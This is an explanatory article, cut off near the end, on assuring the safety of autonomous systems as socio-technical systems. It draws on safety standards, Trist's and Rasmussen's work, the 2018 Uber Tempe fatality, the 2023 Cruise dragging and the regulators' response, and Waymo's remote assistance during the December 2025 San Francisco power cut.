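# Assuring the Safety of Autonomous Systems as Socio-Technical Systems

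## What safety assurance covers and what makes a system socio-technical

Safety assurance is the work of giving justified confidence that a system's risk is acceptable. Engineers do this for aircraft, lifts and nuclear reactors before and after they enter service. For most of its history, safety assurance has focused on whether a machine's parts are reliable and whether the machine behaves as its designers specified.

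An autonomous system is a machine that can operate without a human controlling it, such as a driverless taxi or a hospital delivery robot. Many safety researchers hold that safety assurance must also cover the users, remote staff, operating company, regulator and surroundings, because many hazards arise from how these interact. They call this wider system socio-technical, meaning that people, organisations, tasks, rules and machines together produce an outcome that none of them produces alone. The value of this wider boundary is still disputed, since it makes testing harder and can make it unclear who is accountable for what.

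### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

*Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), a framework commissioned by a programme of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health. Risk is the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, and safety is freedom from unacceptable risk. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm in some circumstances. A wet floor is a hazard even in an empty hospital ward, but it causes harm only if somebody slips.

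Risk depends on both how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. Suppose a delivery robot bumps into someone once in 10,000 operating hours, and the bruised person loses one day of normal life. Suppose it also crushes someone against a wall once in 10 million hours, and that person loses 2,000 days. The expected loss per operating hour is 1/10,000 × 1 = 0.0001 days from bumps and 2,000/10,000,000 = 0.0002 days from crushing. Crushing is a thousand times rarer but carries twice the risk. One robot working 5,000 hours a year would crush someone about once in 2,000 years, but a fleet of 1,000 would do so about once every two years.

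Engineers seldom multiply in this way, because any numerical weighting of bruises against crushed ribs is arbitrary. They usually sort severity into classes, from a single minor injury up to several deaths, and set a tolerable frequency for each class. For civil aircraft, the target is at most one catastrophic event in a billion flying hours. McDermid and colleagues stress that deciding what is tolerable is a social judgement. Doing nothing also carries risk, since nurses who push heavy trolleys hurt their backs.

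### Where the standards draw the boundary

The parent standard for much of this work is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers functional safety, the absence of unacceptable risk from malfunctions of electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), the third edition of the general part, covers the use of such equipment to carry out safety functions, typically a sensor and controller that shut a valve when pressure climbs too high. The software part of the second edition (IEC, 2010) covers risks from software faults and failures. Voting on the new general part closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for the third edition.

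ISO 26262 adapts the same approach to road vehicles. It too concerns faults, such as a steering controller that sends a wrong command or a sensor that stops working.

A camera system can be free of faults, however, and still mistake a pale lorry for bright sky. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers such hazards. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency may lie in the specification, for example if it doesn't require the car to recognise an overturned lorry, or in the performance of the electronics that implement it. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. A carmaker needs both standards because, according to ISO, acceptable safety depends on addressing hazards from both failures and insufficiencies.

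These standards do cover some human behaviour. The scope of ISO 21448 includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, which would cover a driver dozing off while using a lane-keeping system. It also includes remote users and back offices when their help or messages can affect the vehicle's decisions and lead to a hazard. But the standard's subject is still a function of electronic systems in a series-production vehicle, so a remote centre's staffing rota matters only if it affects what the vehicle does.

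There are strong practical reasons to limit safety assurance to the machine. A manufacturer can specify what the machine must do, test it against that specification, and take responsibility for the result. Tests on a closed track are also more repeatable than tests of a taxi company. Wider systems tend to span countries and organisations, so the people responsible for managing them lack authority over many of their parts. McDermid and colleagues give the example of an automated car. For someone studying its driving performance, the system is a set of electronic components that sense, decide and actuate, while for someone studying a mobility service, it also includes other traffic and the city's infrastructure. Neither boundary is the true one, because people choose boundaries for a purpose and their choices reflect their biases.

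The narrow boundary has also worked in some cases. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) cites the Docklands Light Railway in London, whose trains run automatically, as an older kind of autonomous system with a good safety record. But assurance could concentrate on the trains because their surroundings were already controlled, with physical barriers to keep people off the tracks and a signalling system to control the traffic.

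### Coal faces and ferries

The word "socio-technical" comes from research on coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute, a London centre for research on groups and organisations, was studying British industry's recovery from the war. Productivity in the newly nationalised mines was not keeping pace with mechanisation. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls that Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire. In a new seam he found small groups of men who swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. Output was high and accidents were infrequent.

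The rest of the pit used the mechanised "longwall" method, in which a large group of men worked one long coal face. Management had divided the work into one-man, one-task jobs and left coordination to supervisors. Trist and Bamforth (1951) analysed this conventional arrangement in *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, after the regional coal board, wary of giving groups more autonomy, had stopped the research on the alternative. Trist concluded that an organisation's technical and social systems need to be designed together, because its results depend on how well the two fit.

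A later study by Trist, Higgin and colleagues, reported in *Alternative Work Organizations*, compared two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits in the Durham coalfield. Both faces used the same cutting technology and had the same set of jobs. On the first face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own pay and task. On the second, 41 men shared one pay packet and rotated through the tasks. Men were absent because of accidents for 6.8 per cent of possible shifts on the first face and 3.2 per cent on the second.

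One pair of faces is weak evidence, and lost shifts are an imperfect count of accidents, since men who like their work may return to it sooner. The mechanism is more persuasive than the percentages. Under the divided arrangement, cuttermen earned by the yard and fillers by the ton, and neither lost anything by leaving problems for the next shift. Fillers set roof supports with little thought for the men who would have to move the conveyor, and those men left withdrawn supports in the track of the cutting machine. A quarter of all face time went on extra work that one group had created for another. Inspecting the cutting machine alone would not have revealed the supports left in its path.

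Trist was mostly concerned with output and the quality of working life. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher at Risø National Laboratory, applied socio-technical thinking to accidents. His group started by designing control systems for hazardous plants. Accident records then led them to study the operators, then the people who plan operators' work, and eventually managers and lawmakers. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) arranges all of these in a hierarchy. Government passes laws, which regulators and industry associations turn into regulations. A company turns regulations into policy, its management turns policy into plans, and its staff act on the plans. At the bottom is the work itself, the physical process that can hurt someone. Information travels back up the hierarchy as logs, incident reports and safety reviews.

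Rasmussen sees this as a control loop and argues that safety depends on the whole loop keeping the process within bounds. He gives two reasons why studying each level alone is not enough. First, his group often found that a local safety improvement lost its effect because workers adapted their behaviour in ways nobody had predicted. Second, competition pushes every level towards cheaper and faster work near the edge of what is safe.

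Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open. His diagram of the causes includes equipment that a shipyard had added, overloaded lorries, excess passengers, berth design, time pressure from operations managers and the crew's working patterns. People in separate departments were each economising within their own remit, and none of them could see how far their colleagues had already reduced the ship's safety margins.

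### How working parts add up to harm

The older approach treats a system as a set of connected mechanical parts, which can miss failures caused by how people work. If a trolley has two brakes and each fails on one trip in 1,000, both fail together on one trip in a million, provided the failures are independent. But if one mechanic services both brakes and, rushed by the work schedule, skips the same check on each, the failures are no longer independent. If this leaves both brakes bad on one trip in 10,000, the real figure is a hundred times worse than the calculated one. Rasmussen likewise attributes several famous accidents, including Zeebrugge and Bhopal, to whole organisations drifting under cost pressure rather than to independent failures that happened to coincide.

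Harm can also occur when nothing fails. In a hypothetical hospital, delivery robots must stop immediately when the fire alarm sounds, so that they do not run into people who are leaving. Fire doors must close when the alarm sounds, but never onto an object, so that they do not crush anyone. Staff are told to leave the robots alone during an alarm. One night the alarm sounds while a robot is halfway through a doorway. The robot stops, the door stays open, the nurses leave the robot alone as instructed, and smoke fills the next ward. Every part has met its specification. The makers of the robot and the door could each test for years without finding this hazard. Someone at the hospital could find it in an afternoon with a floor plan, but only if the hospital had made someone responsible for looking.

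Cases like the blocked fire door are why safety researchers call safety an emergent property. The term has a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, which McDermid and colleagues take from complex systems theory, nobody can predict the behaviour of the whole even if they know the parts and their interactions. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses the weak sense, in which an emergent property is simple to describe at the level of the whole but awkward to describe at the level of the parts. The blocked fire door is emergent only in the weak sense, so analysis before deployment can catch it. With strong emergence, there would be little to do except watch the system in use and correct it in small steps.

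The Boeing 737 MAX case has elements of both views. Two of the airliners crashed after a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down. McDermid and colleagues class this as a systemic failure, meaning that the unsafe behaviour came from the whole system, including the pilots, and they think a simulation with pilots responding to failures might have revealed it. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing had argued to regulators that the function's good performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the airliner's version differed in ways that nobody had explained to the pilots. But a faulty sensor set off the sequence in both crashes, so a defender of component-level assurance can fairly reply that better engineering of one component would have prevented them. That reply doesn't explain why the company and its regulator accepted the component as it was.

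### What autonomy and cognition add

The case for a wider boundary applies even to simple machines, but it is more pressing for those that engineers describe as autonomous or cognitive. The German application rule VDE-AR-E 2842-61 combines the two terms into a single category. "Autonomous" means that the machine operates without a human controlling it, and "cognitive" means that it does so by forming a picture of its situation and choosing actions on that basis.

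McDermid and colleagues (2024) break the process into four steps: sense, understand, decide and act. A delivery robot's laser scanner measures distances, its software classifies one cluster of points as a person, a planner picks a route around that person, and the motors move the robot along it. The division is useful because the steps fail in different ways. The robot may mistake a child for a laundry bag, or it may classify everything correctly and still choose a detour that cuts off a patient on crutches.

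Such machines work in open surroundings. A hospital corridor, for example, has no barriers to keep people out, and designers cannot list everything the machines will encounter there. Hazards also depend on the surroundings, so the same humanoid robot presents different dangers in a retirement home and in a factory.

Specifications also become incomplete. Someone driving from York to London starts with a goal and works out most of the details on the way, using a lifetime's understanding of roads and people. When a computer does the driving, it has to work out those details instead. With machine learning, developers often don't write down the objective; they supply examples, and the software extracts a pattern from them. Testing against the specification is then less informative than it used to be, because much of what matters was never written into it.

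Finally, automation changes people's own tasks. Trist noted this in studies of automated chemical plants and power stations from around 1960. Workers there monitored and adjusted the technology from outside it, so they needed to perceive and interpret rather than lift and turn. Automation had replaced one job with another that was usually harder to specify. People who supervise a machine that rarely needs them grow complacent and lose track of the situation, which is why Kroll and colleagues consider human backups to automation generally ineffective. A design that relies on the operator to intervene depends on a person whose reliability nobody has measured.

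The 2024 article's systematic approach to autonomy keeps established methods, such as the search for single points of failure, and adds to them. On that view, the socio-technical argument justifies analysing more of what surrounds the machine without analysing the machine itself any less.

### The assurance case

Engineers need somewhere to put the results, and the usual place is an assurance case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds. When the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case. For the hospital robot, a very small one might run:

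- Claim: the robot will not injure people by running into them in the ward corridors.
- Argument: it detects anyone within two metres and, at its permitted speed, stops within half a metre.
- Evidence: detection trials with staff and patients, and braking tests on the ward's own floor.

The argument is easy to follow, so it is also easy to challenge. Does it hold if a person steps out of a side room one pace ahead of the robot? Who makes sure that a software update doesn't change the permitted speed? What if the cleaners change the floor polish? Answering these questions means looking beyond the robot to the building or the organisation that runs it. McDermid and colleagues accordingly define a safety case as justifying a system for a specific application in a specific environment. Their procedure begins with the operating context, and a later phase covers what the machine will do outside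 that context, where handing control back to a human may be impracticable.

An assurance case can contain a narrow or a wide argument, and like any documentation, it can become an empty exercise. Kroll and colleagues value assurance cases because they let an organisation specify who makes each claim and who is responsible for challenging it, but they warn that a critic without independence or influence provides only the appearance of scrutiny.

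The paper by Kroll and colleagues is the most recent general statement of the socio-technical thesis, and it is aimed at the AI industry. The "AUC" in its title is a common score for how well a model separates one class of cases from another. The paper draws on the histories of disasters, including the Challenger shuttle, Chernobyl and the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank. Because these cases were picked for ending badly, they cannot show how often sound components lead to disaster. Chernobyl is also an awkward example of parts working as intended, since inserting the reactor's control rods could briefly raise its power. But the thesis is only that sound components are not enough to establish that a system is safe, and one blocked fire door is enough to support that. It does not depend on Chernobyl or on how often such failures happen. High benchmark scores, robustness to disturbed inputs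 and good results on tests of fairness or alignment are all properties of a component. Kroll and colleagues call them necessary for responsible design, "but they do not on their own establish safety".

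## The fatal Uber test drive in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own experimental driving system. A test operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal liability, reconstructed the crash from the car's logs and cameras. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the software, the operator, the company and the state, so readers can use it to compare a narrow account of the death with a wide one.

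### The last six seconds

Uber's system detected objects with a laser scanner (lidar), radar and cameras. Its software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle's goal, for instance, was usually to continue along its lane.

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it discarded the object's previous positions and started tracking it again. The software also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

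| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None, clear of the car |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
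| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Herzberg was walking across the road from left to right the whole time, but each time the software reclassified her, it dropped her sideways movement from its calculation. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. 0.3 seconds later, that was no longer possible.

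By then, the car could avoid her only by braking harder than Uber allowed the software to. Uber had capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which braking could build up at 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a hazard required more than this, the software held off braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and gave the operator a chance to take over. It didn't alert the operator during that second. Uber introduced this delay, which it called "action suppression", because false alarms would otherwise have made the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking harder would have made the crash less severe.

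Based on the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately, within both limits, would have reduced the impact speed only from the actual 39 mph to about 35 mph, because the brakes would still have been building up force when the car reached her. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the same calculation gives an impact speed of about 23 mph.

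The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. Its factory system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation probably overstates the system's performance, since it assumed ideal sensors and the pedestrian function worked only up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

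Meanwhile, the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. Her last glance down began about six seconds before impact and lasted five. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

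### What the board concluded

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her. It named three contributing factors at Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully because it usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

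Uber's self-driving group employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also did that job. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules. Because reviews were so rare, that count is a poor measure of how common phone use was. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a video of this operator before the crash, and she had received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

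Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. To run more cars, Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet that made the recording simpler. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). The NTSB concluded that the change had removed a safeguard, because a second person could have spotted a hazard and reminded the driver of her duties. She would probably not have streamed a show for the whole trip with a colleague in the next seat.

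Arizona let developers test with a person in the car without applying for permission or submitting a safety plan. An executive order issued 17 days before the crash required a written statement on safety only from companies testing with nobody inside, so the operator's presence exempted Uber. At the federal level, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but these were voluntary and the agency did not evaluate them.

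### Why people are poor monitors of reliable machines

Uber's plan for emergencies depended on a person noticing a rare failure and reacting within seconds. Psychologists had warned about such plans for decades. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that designers automate work because they think people are unreliable, and then leave people the tasks that the designers cannot automate, including checking that the automation works. Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Making operators keep a log was a common remedy, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

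Bainbridge also noted that people need time to regain control. Operators in process plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. She concluded that the response to failures that unfold within a few seconds has to be automatic, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Uber's software instead paused its automatic response for a second in case a person took over.

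The evidence from driving is less absolute than Bainbridge's half-hour limit. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 papers on how well people stay alert in partially automated cars. The samples ranged from 10 to 184 people and the drives from 2 to 60 minutes, and all but two of the papers used simulators. Drivers using automation commonly responded to sudden events more slowly than manual drivers did, and more slowly the longer they had been driving. In the largest study, participants drove a simulator for 35 minutes, either manually or in a car where they could use automation. Their self-reported engagement fell significantly more when they used the automation.

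Other studies suggest that the loss is real but often modest. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, which tested air traffic controllers, cites a 15 per cent drop in target detection over 30 minutes of a monotonous task. *Mind the road*, a simulator study that recorded drivers' brain activity, found no overall effect of time or automation on how fast people responded to hazards, although their responses slowed slightly over time with automation and stayed fairly stable in manual driving. Giving people more to do doesn't necessarily prevent this decline. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, people tracked a target in a driving-based task while responding to other signals, and their performance declined within about 12 minutes. The results supported both overload and underload as explanations.

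A modest slowing of responses does not explain why someone would watch television while supervising a test car. McWilliams and Ward excluded studies that involved other tasks, so their evidence is about people who were trying to pay attention. According to *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, drivers whose vigilance has dropped are likely to turn to other activities, but the Tempe operator had set up her phone before she left the garage, which fits complacency built up over earlier drives better than fatigue during this one.

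The operator had already driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. If the software made a potentially fatal mistake once in 1,000 trips, about 93 per cent of operators would complete 73 trips without seeing one, and they would have good reason to feel safe. Uber's fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times, so at that rate it would have made about 50 such mistakes. The company could therefore judge far better than any operator how much supervision the car needed. Improving the software makes this problem worse because, as the NTSB noted, people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail, an effect that tests of the software alone cannot measure.

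*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, argues that human variability is an indispensable asset and that few common safety measures would work without it. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing away from crosswalks during tests. Presumably some of them had been compensating for the gap in the software.

### Three layers of explanation

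Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *Safety, Complexity, and Automated Driving*, used the crash to illustrate the framework from *Safer Complex Systems*. Like Rasmussen's hierarchy, it divides a system into layers:

- **Governance** covers the laws, standards and incentives through which society sets an acceptable level of risk.
- **Management** coordinates design, operation and maintenance, including between companies.
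- **Task and technical** covers the machine and the work of the people around it. It includes people who never agreed to take part, such as Herzberg.

Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, keep the same division but call the last layer "technical and human factors".

Investigators looking only for faults in the car would have found almost none. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and investigators found no relevant mechanical defects. The system also delayed braking, as Uber had designed it to.

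The task and technical layer adds two factors, the inadequate design and the distracted operator. *Safety assurance under uncertainty* (Burton, 2022) relates both to ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality. The failure to detect a pedestrian correctly is a functional insufficiency, and the operator's failure to monitor is a foreseeable misuse. A vehicle-centred standard can therefore cover much of this layer, although the first version of ISO 21448 appeared only in 2019.

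The management layer helps to explain why several safeguards were missing at once. Uber's engineers delayed braking partly because they expected the operator to step in. The company disabled Volvo's emergency braking to avoid a conflict with its own system, which was in some respects weaker at emergency braking. It removed the second person because the tablet had made the job easier. Each decision had a sensible reason, but each relied on another safeguard that Uber had also weakened, much as separate departments had used up the safety margins of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*. Uber used motorised dummies to train its operators to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, but its software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing there. Some people at the company clearly expected such crossings, but nobody had the job of checking that the software could handle them.

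The governance layer concerns who could have challenged these decisions before the car went onto public roads. Burton and colleagues argue that Arizona tried to both accommodate and regulate business, and that it lost control of the risk. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators. This would at least have required Uber to explain in writing how a lone operator would stay alert.

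The framework is better at organising these findings than at producing new ones, since Burton and colleagues took their account of the accident from the NTSB. They also describe the operator as inadequately trained, whereas the board found that she had completed at least three weeks of training and ruled out her knowledge of the system as a factor. They call the behaviour of the car and the operator emergent in the strong sense, meaning unpredictable, but complacency had been a familiar problem for decades. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events was predictable "except for the exact time and place". If so, an ordinary safety analysis that included the operator and the company could have identified it.

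### The case for blaming the machine

Better software would very probably have saved Herzberg, and a defender of the narrow boundary can point to this. Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version classified her as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Volvo's simulation and the Thatcham test also support this claim. Bainbridge's argument about fast failures supports leaving emergency braking to the machine, and a finished driverless car would have no operator to fall back on.

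However, Uber ran that simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had had months to study. The result shows that they had fixed this problem, but not how the software would handle the next unfamiliar situation. Companies test cars because the software is unfinished, so a plan for testing on public roads has to keep people safe when the software fails. Some of the car's weaknesses also resulted from management decisions. Within nine months of the crash, Uber had worked with Volvo to change its radar frequencies and set priorities between the two braking systems, which suggests that the conflict had been due more to Uber's priorities than to technical limits.

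Evidence that better software would have prevented the death doesn't show that software was the only problem, because an attentive operator would probably have prevented it too. Still, the evidence is stronger for the technical fixes than for the organisational ones. Simulations and a track test support better braking, while the case for a second operator rests mostly on plausible reasoning. The case for state permits is weaker still. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had examined whether state rules make testing safer.

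### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By November 2019 it was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at up to 25 mph. Uber began leaving Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, let the software brake hard to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up. The updated software kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

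Uber also put a second person back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. The central reservation beside the crash site had a decorative brick path that looked like a place to cross, despite signs telling people not to. The city of Tempe replaced the path with rocks.

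Uber created a safety department independent of its development and testing teams, and hired experienced people to run it. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. The company also began building a safety management system, a set of documented processes and responsibilities for finding and controlling risk, and expected the work to take four to five years. The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit, but it had no measurements of their effect.

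Governance changed least after the crash. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days later. Pennsylvania issued guidance in July 2018, and its officials said the crash had significantly influenced it. For tests above 25 mph, the state asked for either a second person in the front or enhanced training for a single operator. The NTSB urged NHTSA to make safety self-assessments mandatory and to evaluate them. In November 2019, other developers could still test in Arizona the way Uber had on the night of the crash.

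## Driverless taxis in San Francisco, 2023 and 2025

Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, which had an operator who could have braked, the robotaxis that Cruise and Waymo ran in San Francisco had nobody at the wheel, so any human help had to come from elsewhere. Cruise was a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), and Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a driverless car may use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether it may carry paying passengers.

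In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged an injured woman along a street. In December 2025, a power cut left Waymo cars standing at junctions across the city, some of them in the way of fire crews and an ambulance.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian, threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, and fled. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), its software detected a person but wrongly classified the event as a side-impact collision. The car then began to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and severely injured her.

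Cruise had no control over the first impact, and Self Drive News describes the robotaxi's own collision with the woman as unavoidable. But the dragging was avoidable, because the car had already stopped. Pulling over after a minor side impact is a safety measure meant to get the car out of the way of other traffic. The software misclassified this collision as a minor side impact, for which pulling over would have been sensible. Better software would have prevented the dragging, as would a rule that a car stays where it is after hitting a person until somebody has checked underneath.

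The NTSB describes a later collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked and hit a child, who fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. This was a much simpler case because the child was clearly no longer near the wheels, but it shows how a person can check the scene before a car moves again.

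### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise and GM commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with the authorities. The report is 195 pages long, according to Smart Cities Dive. Cruise said the firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents.

On 3 October, the day after the collision, Cruise staff met regulators and city officials and played, or tried to play, a 45-second video that showed the dragging, but they did not mention it aloud. ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision* quotes the law firm's finding that transmission problems had hindered or prevented regulators from seeing the dragging. Some Cruise employees already knew about it but had not told the colleagues who would brief the regulators. Those colleagues found out while watching the video with officials,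 according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with making sure the media knew that another car had hit the woman first, and they did not correct the public account once they knew about the dragging.

Quinn Emanuel said the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. The legal scholar Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that the firm's report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention GM's. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report with NHTSA, the federal vehicle-safety regulator, about the collision, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

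The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Self Drive News attributes the suspension to the company's failure to disclose details in its first meetings with regulators. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations, and Cruise offered to settle a separate case before the Public Utilities Commission (Cruise, 2024). Fortune (2024) described a purge of Cruise's leadership and the loss of about a quarter of its workforce. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

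The concealment mattered to other road users, although it did not injure the woman and a narrow account of the accident could therefore leave it out. Regulators learn about dangerous behaviour largely from the companies they regulate, and for 22 days other Cruise cars could have made the same mistake. In Rasmussen's terms, information that should have travelled up the hierarchy stopped partway, a weakness that no test of the car's software would have revealed.

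### How remote assistance works

Remote assistance is help from distant staff who advise or authorise a driverless vehicle without driving it continuously. Waymo explained its system in a February 2026 letter, which the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published with other companies' replies to the senator's questions. When a Waymo car encounters something ambiguous, its software sends a question to a shared pool of agents, who do not monitor particular cars. An available agent with the right training answers and then returns to the pool. The agent may only need to say whether a passenger has left the cabin dirty, or may need to suggest a path around an obstacle. The software can reject the advice, and it controls steering and braking throughout.

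Agents usually answer a car's question within seconds, and Waymo says the car resolves most questions itself before an agent replies. A specialist team deals with collisions, the police and towing. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half its agents were in the United States and half in the Philippines.

Companies differ in how much control they give these staff. Tesla told Markey that its remote operators could take over a car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo said it had never used remote driving. It had a tool that could prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but had used it only in training.

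Waymo plans its staffing from records of how requests vary by city, time of day and expected mileage, which is a reasonable way to prepare for an ordinary day.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation from a remote agent before proceeding, and waited at the junction for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

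In a filing to the Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) said that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency (SFMTA) wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | Waymo's first record of dark signals |
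| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests far exceed their usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers ask Waymo to remove a car that is blocking a fire crew's route to a working fire |
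| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports about stopped robotaxis |

Cars normally request help for largely unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked lorry in one place and a street party miles away. The power cut gave hundreds of cars the same reason at the same time. The confirmation checks made each car more careful at its junction, but they also made the whole fleet depend on a limited number of people. Waymo did not explain in its filing why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed.

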